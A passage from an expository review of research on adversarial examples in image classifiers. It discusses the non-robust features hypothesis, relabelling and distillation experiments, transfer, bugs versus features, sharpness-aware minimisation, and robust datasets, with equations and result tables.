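Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise, which has no visible content. Networks trained only on this perturbed noise correctly classified 28% to 33% of real MNIST digits, depending on the attack, and 26% to 30% of Fashion-MNIST images. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for the network to extract features that work on them.

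In 2026, Mouton and colleagues ran the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes X-rays, ultrasounds, CT scans and tissue samples. They perturbed each correctly classified training image towards a random class, within an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and trained a new network on the perturbed images. Because some classes are much more common than others, they reported balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

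The new networks did well above chance on all five tasks. Their balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the original data. On PneumoniaMNIST, where the task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Repeating the experiment with a perturbation budget of 8/255 gave the same overall pattern.

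However, the study had no fixed-target version, so some of the 59.24% and the 81.62% could come from the leakage that Goh found. The study provides no way to estimate how much. A comparison with adversarially trained networks gives separate evidence that non-robust features help. These networks, which rely mainly on robust features, reached 76.08% on PathMNIST, 12 points less than networks with ordinary training. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, they reached 72.60%, compared with 82.90% for ordinary training. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy for other reasons, so these gaps don't show exactly how much non-robust features help.

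The medical images also show how narrowly this research uses the word "useful", which refers only to data from the same distribution. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on copies of the test images altered by changes such as blur, noise, different contrast and stronger compression. On PathMNIST, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.78%. On most tasks, networks that had learned only from perturbations fell to just above chance. The patterns that attacks exploit can therefore be real regularities of a dataset but unreliable signs of disease.

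### Distillation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used this network to label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, with their incorrect labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

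In another experiment, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. When he adjusted the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

Wallace attributes the result to distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how it classifies, and a new network can learn some of this from the first network's mistakes. In his view, the MIT group's experiment is a special case of this effect, which does not require the perturbations.

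The MIT group replied that this agrees with their hypothesis. Their experiments work even when the new network has a different architecture from the first, so it can't simply be copying the first network's weights. It can, however, learn which features the first network uses. If those features were useless on real images, a network that learned them would do badly on the test set. The group explains Wallace's results in the same way. A half-trained network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a green field "frog". A new network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

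The group also argued that many labels from a network aren't enough to reconstruct it. As few as $d+1$ labelled points are enough to recover a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, but deep networks are far more flexible, and earlier researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran built a dataset of successful adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing useful.

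Wallace's results show that a network can learn something about a task without correct labels or perturbations. But in Wallace's dataset, the first network chose each label based on the picture, whereas in the MIT group's datasets, a random draw or a fixed rule determined the label before the attack began. Without the perturbations, a network trained on the random-target dataset would learn nothing, and one trained on the fixed-target dataset would learn the shifted labels. So even if "distillation" is a fair name for both experiments, the information in the MIT group's experiment has to pass through the perturbations.

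Wallace also gives a small example that seems to need no useful features. He assigned random labels to 32 points in a square, trained a network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples made from the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Random labels contain no pattern that could generalise, so the second network must have recovered part of what the first had memorised. However, Wallace tested the second network on the same points the first had trained on. The MIT group tested on new photographs, where recovering memorised labels wouldn't help.

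### Transfer between architectures

Researchers knew about transfer years before the feature explanation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported it, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed both adversarial vulnerability and transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

If attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, an architecture that readily learns the features used by a ResNet-50 should be more vulnerable than others to attacks made for a ResNet-50. It should also learn a lot from the fixed-target dataset, where only those features lead to the correct answer.

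Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the fixed-target dataset were also fooled more often. The same pattern appeared when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong label.

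Five architectures are a small sample, and a correlation among them could have other causes. Adversarial examples designed not to transfer provide more direct evidence. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt their datasets with such examples, the new networks' accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% with random targets and from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed targets. Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also fit the trend line from the five architectures.

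### Why a perturbation resembles the training data

For a linear classifier, it is possible to calculate what a perturbation contains. Suppose there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the score is $w^\top x$. Training starts from $w = 0$ and lowers a loss that gets smaller as the score agrees more with the label. The gradient for each example is a multiple of the example itself, so every update adds some amount of $y_n x_n$ to the weights. After any number of steps,

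$$w = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n, \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0 .$$

The weights are a weighted sum of the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$, so the best $L_2$ perturbation towards a target label $t_n$ is

$$\delta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

Each perturbation is therefore a faint, blended copy of the whole training set. A new linear classifier trained from zero on the perturbed images and their target labels has the weights

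$$w' = \sum_n \mu_n t_n (x_n + \delta_n) = \sum_n \mu_n t_n x_n + \varepsilon \Big(\sum_n \mu_n\Big) \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu_n \ge 0 .$$

The sum over $t_n x_n$ comes from the visible images with their wrong labels. The other term is the original classifier. It adds up across examples because the target label appears in both the perturbation and the training label, and $t_n^2 = 1$.

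With random targets, the visible images mostly cancel. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and there are 50,000 images, each with length 14 after centring and a weight of 1 (as with the simple correlation loss). The visible images then add up to a vector with a typical length of $14\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 3,100. The perturbations add up to a vector of length $0.5 \times 50{,}000 = 25{,}000$, about eight times as long, so the new classifier ends up close to the original one even though each perturbation is tiny compared with its image.

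The fixed-target version with two classes means flipping every label, so that $t_n = -y_n$. Let $m$ be the average of $y_n x_n$, which is half the difference between the two class averages if the classes are equally common. With equal weights, $w$ is a positive multiple of $m$, and $w'$ is proportional to

$$\left( \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert m \rVert} - 1 \right) m .$$

If $\lVert m \rVert$ is 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the factor is about 0.67, and the new classifier makes the same decisions as the original, even though every training label was wrong. If $\lVert m \rVert$ is 2 with the same $\varepsilon$, the factor is −0.75, and the new classifier makes the opposite decision every time.

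The turning point, $\varepsilon = \lVert m \rVert$, is also where the feature $w^\top x$ stops being robust. Its correlation with the label under attack is proportional to $\lVert m \rVert - \varepsilon$, so it is negative exactly when $\varepsilon > \lVert m \rVert$. In this simple case, the fixed-target experiment therefore recovers the original classifier only if that classifier uses a non-robust feature. The reversal for robust features matches the group's control, in which classifiers trained on a dataset made with a robust network learned the shifted labels. With random targets, the perturbation term is positive whether or not the feature is robust, which is why robust features can leak.

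The calculation also gives a simple reason why perturbations transfer between classifiers. Two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same distribution have weights built from similar class averages, so a perturbation made for one will usually work on the other. Each classifier's weights also contain some chance patterns from its own training sample, and so do the perturbations made from them. The information these perturbations carry about the training set is useful on new images only to the extent that the original classifier generalises.

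### Theorems for neural networks

Kumano and colleagues extended this argument to neural networks with one hidden layer. They start from a theorem by Frei and colleagues (2023), which shows that such a network, if trained for long enough, has the same boundary between the classes as a linear classifier whose weights are a sum of training examples. A perturbation that moves an image across this boundary is again a weighted sum of the training images, and the new network's boundary has the same two terms as $w'$ above. With random target labels, the new network agrees with the original on nearly every input, with a probability of at least 99.99%, as the number of examples and dimensions grows. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training examples and have little in common with the rest.

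The main difficulty is that the training examples must be almost perpendicular to one another. If they all have the same length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be less than $1/(3N)$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For 50,000 images this limit is below 0.000007, and real photographs are much more alike than that. The proof also requires a perturbation budget that shrinks as the dataset grows, in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $d$ input dimensions, whereas budgets in practice scale with $\sqrt{d}$.

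In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same researchers removed the restrictions on the data and the budget, at the price of requiring a very wide network. In such a network each weight hardly moves during training, a situation known as lazy training, and this makes the mathematics almost linear. The two sets of assumptions are as follows:

| | Perpendicular-data theorem | Wide-network theorem |
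| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Two classes, nearly perpendicular examples | Two classes, any distribution |
| Network | One hidden layer of any width, no bias terms, fixed output weights | One hidden layer, width growing at least with $d^2$, bias terms allowed, fixed output weights |
| Training | Infinitely small steps, run to the limit | Infinitely small steps, any length of time |
| Attack | On the equivalent linear boundary | One gradient step on the network itself |
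| Budget | Very small | Any |

In the wide-network theorem, a perturbation to image $x_n$ is still a weighted sum of training images, plus a small remainder, but the weights now depend on $x_n$. A training image gets more weight if it activates many of the same hidden units as $x_n$.

A network trained only on the perturbations gives an input $z$ the same label as the original network if three conditions hold. The first two require $z$ to be far enough from the decision boundaries of two simplified functions, one standing in for each network. The third requires the two functions to agree about $z$. This last condition assumes much of what one would like to prove, although the functions are explicit and anyone with the data can check them. A similar result covers perturbations placed on real images. The required width is very large for photographs, since $d^2$ is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10,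 but about 100 hidden units were enough in experiments with synthetic Gaussian data.

Neither theorem covers the experiment, which used deep networks, ten classes and 100-step attacks. Both show that the new network's predictions agree with the original's, not that either network is accurate. In that respect they describe distillation through perturbations. Whether the distilled features are useful depends on how well the original network classifies new images.

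*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate adversarial perturbations by their labels even when they are made for a two-layer network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the data. Perturbations can therefore have a simple, learnable relation to their labels without containing any feature of real images, so high accuracy in classifying perturbations alone would not be evidence for the feature account. The 43.7% accuracy is evidence for it because the test images were unaltered.

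## Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The relabelling experiments show that standard attacks change patterns that predict real labels, but they do not show that every attack must. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network almost every time, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing about real images.

### Fooling one network and no others

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a picture of a dog "airplane". Airplane photos usually have a blue background, so following the gradient towards "airplane" plausibly makes the picture slightly bluer. Other networks trained on the same classes would respond to that change too. The gradient may also contain a part that affects only the attacked network, and Nakkiran wanted an attack that used this part alone.

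He trained a ResNet-18, $f$, on CIFAR-10, and then ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. For a picture with correct class $y$ and target class $t$, his attack lowers the combined loss

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term is small when $f$ classifies the image as "airplane", and the sum is small when the other ten networks still classify it as "dog". Apart from this loss, the attack is ordinary PGD. With cross-entropy, the sum has almost no gradient while the ten networks assign "dog" a probability near 1. It mainly affects the attack after a step lowers that probability, when its gradient pushes the next step to raise it again.

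Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack. He counted an image as transferring only if this network also predicted the target class.

| Budget | Attack | Success on $f$ | Transfer to a new network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Combined loss | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
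| $L_2$, 2.5 | Combined loss | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Requiring the attack to avoid fooling the other networks lowers its success rate by at most one percentage point. So for nearly every picture, the attacked network has a weakness that a new network with the same architecture does not share.

Nakkiran also made fixed-target datasets with both attacks and trained new networks on them. On ordinary test images, these networks had the following accuracies:

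| Attack used to make the dataset | True labels | Shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Combined loss, $L_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Combined loss, $L_2$ | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the combined loss, the new network learns to associate the visible dog with the label "frog" and classifies real dogs as frogs, as one would expect if the perturbations contained nothing useful. However, the combined loss may also add dog features to the picture as well as removing frog features, which would strengthen the association between dogs and the label "frog". The random-target version that Crawford and colleagues built avoids this problem because dog features don't predict a randomly drawn label, and their new network still did little better than chance.

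### Which association a network prefers

The PGD results in the same table are relevant to a claim in the MIT group's reply. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that networks trained on their fixed-target dataset generalise better to the non-robust association than to the robust one, meaning that the networks rely more on the perturbation than on the visible content. They argued that the visible content should have remained dominant if PGD had added only a small trace of useful features.

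The appendix they cite supports this for their own dataset (43.7% against 16.2%), but Nakkiran's $L_\infty$ version gives the opposite result (23.7% against 40.4%), and his $L_2$ version gives the true labels only a narrow lead. So the preference isn't a general property of networks trained on PGD perturbations.

The perturbation budgets don't easily explain the difference in results. Both of Nakkiran's budgets allow longer perturbations than the MIT group's $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and in the linear calculation, larger perturbations make the new classifier rely on them more. The experiments also used different architectures and numbers of attack steps, and neither group tested which difference matters. Still, the 23.7% is far above the 2.5% that Nakkiran got from perturbations that don't transfer, so his PGD perturbations did contain something useful about real images.

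### Black and white squares

A network can become fragile even when the data contain no brittle pattern to learn. Nakkiran demonstrated this with CIFAR-sized images that are entirely black or entirely white, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel and mislabelled 10% of the images. A classifier that uses only average brightness can tell the colours apart even after an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9.

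He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all of the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its prediction on almost every test image. After one pass through the data, the same training had produced a robust classifier.

The distances between the squares help to explain the change. A black square and a white one are about 111 apart in the $L_2$ norm, while two white squares are only about 4.5 apart. To fit a white square labelled "black", the network has to change its output sharply over the short distance between that square and thousands of correctly labelled white ones. Without the pixel noise, all white squares would be identical and no network could give them different labels.

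A classifier could, however, fit the wrong labels without being this fragile. Two white squares almost always differ by nearly 0.2 in at least one pixel value. A classifier that reversed its answer only within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.05 from each mislabelled square would therefore fit every training label and still resist perturbations of 0.01 on new squares. In the trained ResNet-18, the wrong labels affect predictions much farther from the mislabelled squares, so its fragility depends on how networks learn as well as on the labels.

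Engstrom and colleagues agree that the squares are a case of bugs, but point out that standard networks trained on them stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting. The main claim of Ilyas and colleagues still holds, because the useful non-robust features would remain even if the bugs were removed.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, some of which adversarially trained networks fail to fit. When they added more label noise and trained standard networks to fit it perfectly, the networks became easier to attack. But removing noisy labels was not enough to make a network robust, and they say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

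The theory leaves a similar gap. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that with enough training examples, any classifier that fits random label noise is open to attack on at least a quarter of inputs. The result holds for any data distribution confined to a bounded region. For MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2, it requires roughly $10^{784}$ examples, whereas the effect has been seen in experiments with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that this guarantee cannot be much improved without further assumptions about the data or the classifier. Their experiments suggest that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random errors at the same rate, so the squares, with 10% random errors, probably exaggerate the role of label noise in photographs.

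### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Nakkiran designed his attack to find bugs. To estimate how often ordinary PGD finds them, Crawford and colleagues applied their measure of how far a perturbation moves $\tilde f$, the average prediction of an ensemble of four retrained copies of the network. The score of an adversarial example $x'$ made from a picture $x$ is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{D_{y,t}} .$$

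The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. For lists $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$JS(P\Vert Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}} .$$

The denominator $D_{y,t}$ is the average distance, measured the same way, between ordinary images of the original and target classes, so a real change of class scores about 1.

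Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10, which is a strict test for a bug. Suppose the ensemble separates ordinary dogs and cats almost perfectly and assigns a probability of 1 to "dog" for a particular picture. If the perturbation moves 2% of the probability to "cat", the score is about 0.10. If it moves 20%, the score is about 0.33, although the ensemble still classifies the picture as a dog. Many attacks that fail to transfer can therefore score well above the threshold.

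The researchers attacked ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, using targeted PGD with 100 steps and $L_\infty$ budgets:

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
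| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks with the smallest budget are bugs, and at 8/255 almost none are. Part of the early fall comes from the larger number of successes. At 1/255, PGD fools the network on about a third of the test images, so bugs account for roughly 21% of all test images. At 3/255, it fools the network on nearly every image, and bugs account for about 38%. Only after that does the number of bugs fall, to about 14% of images at 5/255. (These are slight overestimates, because they include images that the network got wrong before the attack.)

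The 0.2% at 8/255 shows that PGD rarely finds bugs at that budget, not that few exist. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image with the same budget. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features shape the loss most during training, so the gradient leads to those features once the budget is large enough to alter them. Bugs often need a smaller perturbation, which is why they dominate the weakest attacks.

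Adversarial training raises the perturbation budget needed for both kinds of attack. At 8/255, far fewer attacks succeed against the adversarially trained network, but bugs still make up over a third of those that do. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the corresponding share was 9.4%, so it depends on the dataset.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If bugs and features are separate weaknesses, a training method might reduce one without affecting the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) appears to do this. It resembles adversarial training, but perturbs the weights instead of the picture:

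$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert\le r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\Big].$$

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change $\nu$ to them. Its inventors wanted better accuracy on ordinary images, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that it also gives some robustness. Against $L_2$ perturbations of up to 32/255, robust accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with $L_2$ perturbations gave 57.5% robust accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy to 64.2%.

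Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to more robust features. Their intuition is that changing a layer's weights disturbs its output much as changing the input does. They prove that SAM gives the strong feature relatively more weight in the model with one strong feature and many weak ones, but the effect is small. For a weight perturbation of 0.1, they approximate the increase as 0.7%, whereas adversarial training doubles the relative weight when the input budget is half of $\eta$.

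Crawford and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation. At 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 66.5% with standard training to 79.1% with their SAM network. The share of successful attacks that were bugs, meaning they scored below 0.10, fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. As a share of all test images, bugs fell from about 21% to 6%, while other successful attacks rose from about 12% to 15%. The drop in bugs can therefore account for the entire gain in robust accuracy.

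An attack that follows the gradients of the four other networks has to rely on what the networks have in common. The smallest such perturbation that changed the attacked network's prediction had an average $L_\infty$ size of 0.013 for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 for adversarial training. If shared patterns are a fair stand-in for features, SAM leaves the features as brittle as standard training does.

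The loss around individual adversarial examples fits this account. In the cases that Crawford and colleagues plotted, the loss around a bug rises quickly when the picture changes in a random direction, while the loss around an example that alters features is about as flat as around an ordinary photograph.

Removing bugs this way gives little protection at larger perturbation budgets. At 3/255, the SAM network's robust accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 3.7% for standard training, and at 5/255 both were 0.7%.

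### Whether a shared weakness must be a feature

All of these estimates depend on the assumption that what the four networks share is useful on real images. The networks could also share a quirk of their common architecture or an error from their common training images, such as a mislabelled photograph that they had all fitted.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a shared weakness can arise. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. Suppose an input consists of four numbers, which measure the evidence for classes A to D, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network with only two internal numbers might store A minus C and B minus D, and use these as its scores for A and B.

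If the evidence for classes A, B, C and D is 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, a network that stores A minus C and B minus D scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, and correctly answers A. An attacker then changes each number by 0.03, to 0.57, 0.53, 0.13 and 0.07. There is still more evidence for A than for B, but the scores are now 0.44 and 0.46, so the network answers B. A network that stored A minus D and B minus C would still score A at 0.50 and B at 0.40. The attack transfers only to networks that pack the classes together in the same way.

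Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this type. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks with different starting weights packed the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised the figure to 33%, and a pattern of correlations across all the classes raised it to 98%. None of these attacks changed the correct class. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

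Attacks can transfer almost perfectly between networks because the networks compress the same data in the same way, although a network with more capacity would not have this vulnerability. The compressed scores still predict the label, so they can count as useful, non-robust features under the original definition. They resemble Goh's contaminated features because each score mixes real evidence for one class with irrelevant evidence about another class.

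It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary image classifiers. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, the researchers found similar interference patterns across different starting weights. When the networks had two dimensions before the ten CIFAR-10 class scores, these patterns predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, although strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could raise it in networks without a deliberate bottleneck. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in non-robust networks as in robust ones.

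Networks can also share a weakness because they were trained the same way. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks with different training objectives, such as predicting labels and filling in hidden parts of images. Some of what four identically trained classifiers share may therefore come from their objective. What they share could still help predict labels, but their agreement would be weaker evidence about the data.

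An adversarial example's failure to transfer doesn't prove that it carries no useful feature. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task where adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. Two classifiers can rely on different useful patterns, and an attack on one pattern need not affect the other. This problem is less likely to mislead Crawford and colleagues, because their networks all have the same architecture.

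The relabelling experiment was one of two checks on the measure. It worked with ordinary PGD perturbations but not with non-transferring ones. A new network couldn't have learned to classify real images from a quirk that was useless on them, however many networks shared that quirk. But the result applies to the dataset as a whole, so some of its perturbations could contain useful features while others exploited shared quirks.

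The other check applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples did, and 85.7% went back to the original label. This shows that the non-transferring attacks depend on precise pixel values. It doesn't rule out that the ordinary examples exploit a quirk shared by the networks, since such a quirk could also survive changes that every network had learned to ignore.

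Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that their assumption may fail when separate training runs give very different results. The measure is therefore better at identifying bugs than at confirming features. A more direct test would be to group adversarial examples by score, relabel them with their target classes, and train a separate set of networks, with other architectures, on each group.

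## Whether robustness can be put into the data

If networks are fragile because they learn brittle patterns from their training images, removing those patterns should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. They rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on this "robust dataset" in the ordinary way.

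### Rebuilding the images

Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so the group used a robust network's activations in the layer just before the class scores. Let $g(x)$ be the list of these activations for an image $x$ with label $y$. The group rebuilt each training image in three steps.

1. Draw another training image $x'$ at random, whatever its class.
2. Starting from $x'$, use gradient descent on the pixels to bring the activations close to those of $x$:

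$$x_r = \arg\min_{z \in [0,1]^d} \lVert g(z) - g(x) \rVert_2 .$$

3. After 1,000 steps, save the result with the label $y$.

With no perturbation budget, the image can change a lot. If $x$ shows a dog and $x'$ a truck, the truck gradually turns into something a person can associate with a dog.

The aim was a distribution $\mathcal{D}_R$ in which the features $F$ used by the robust network are as useful as before and all others are useless:

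$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The starting image is unrelated to $x$ so that the second line holds. If the descent started from $x$, the activations would already match, and all the brittle patterns in $x$ would remain. A randomly chosen image of a truck also contains brittle patterns, but they have no connection with the label "dog". This works only if the descent does not change features outside $F$, which the group assumed.

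As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network. The resulting images still looked like the pictures they started from, so most of them seemed mislabelled. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
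| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control shows that training on rebuilt images makes a network robust only if the activations used to rebuild them come from a robust network. Starting from random noise instead of a photograph gave similar results for the robust dataset, with 29.40% robust accuracy at the larger budget.

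Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability comes largely from the data, not from a particular training method or type of model, because ordinary training gives a robust network when the data contain the right features.

Training on the robust dataset still gave much less robustness than adversarial training. The group explained part of the gap by attacking its network on three sets of images with a budget of 0.25. Robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The network therefore lost some robustness because the test images were new to it, and some because ordinary photographs differ from rebuilt ones.

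### Stronger attacks

The group had tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and an attack with a different loss, and neither lowered the network's accuracy by more than two points. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, some of which need no gradients. They trained four types of network on the robust dataset that the MIT group had published:

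| Network | No attack | PGD, $L_2$ 0.5 | AutoAttack, $L_2$ 0.5 | AutoAttack, $L_2$ 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 65.3% | 63.7% | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 26.6% | 0.6% | 8.1% |
| VGG11 | 68.4% | 47.5% | 6.9% | 26.3% |
| ResNet20 | 72.4% | 35.7% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

The small network seems almost immune to PGD, but AutoAttack fools it on nearly every image. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence. When a network is nearly certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, so rounding errors can swamp it and leave PGD with no useful direction to follow.

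One remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. With $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct class a score of 6 and the others 2 and 1. The cross-entropy is about 0.025. Multiplying all three scores by ten reduces it to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ but leaves the rescaled loss at −0.8.

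These results don't show that the 2019 figures were wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues used smaller networks and trained them without data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops). They also chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under simple gradient attacks, which may have favoured networks with vanishing gradients.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* shows how much augmentation matters. It reports AutoAttack results for ResNet-18s that differed only in the augmentation used when training on an $L_2$ robust dataset:

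| Augmentation | No attack | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Under AutoAttack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, a model trained with augmentation classifies about a fifth of test images correctly, close to the 21.85% that the MIT group measured with PGD. The original result therefore mostly holds at this budget, though the robustness is modest.

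The same paper trained networks on a robust dataset using the labels only for a final linear classifier. In one method, contrastive learning, a network learns to give altered copies of the same picture similar representations. Under all four training objectives tested, networks trained on the rebuilt images kept at least 79% of the accuracy they reached with original images. But robust accuracy with contrastive learning was 0.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The paper concludes that data are not the only source of vulnerability. However, ordinary supervised training on the same type of dataset, built with an $L_\infty$-robust network, reached only 3.52%, so a different objective could not have lowered robustness by much.

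### The 2026 replication

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50s and $L_\infty$ attacks:

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At 3/255 the robust dataset makes a large difference, and the control again makes none. At 5/255 robust accuracy falls to 9.3%, and at 8/255 the benefit has almost disappeared. The 2.0% at 8/255 doesn't contradict the 2019 measurements, because that budget allows perturbations more than three times as long, in the $L_2$ norm, as the largest allowed in that experiment. But it does show that the network is not robust in the way the adversarially trained one is.

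On the house-number photographs of SVHN, the robust dataset raised robust accuracy at 5/255 from 17.5% to 37.5%, while adversarial training gave 82.1%.

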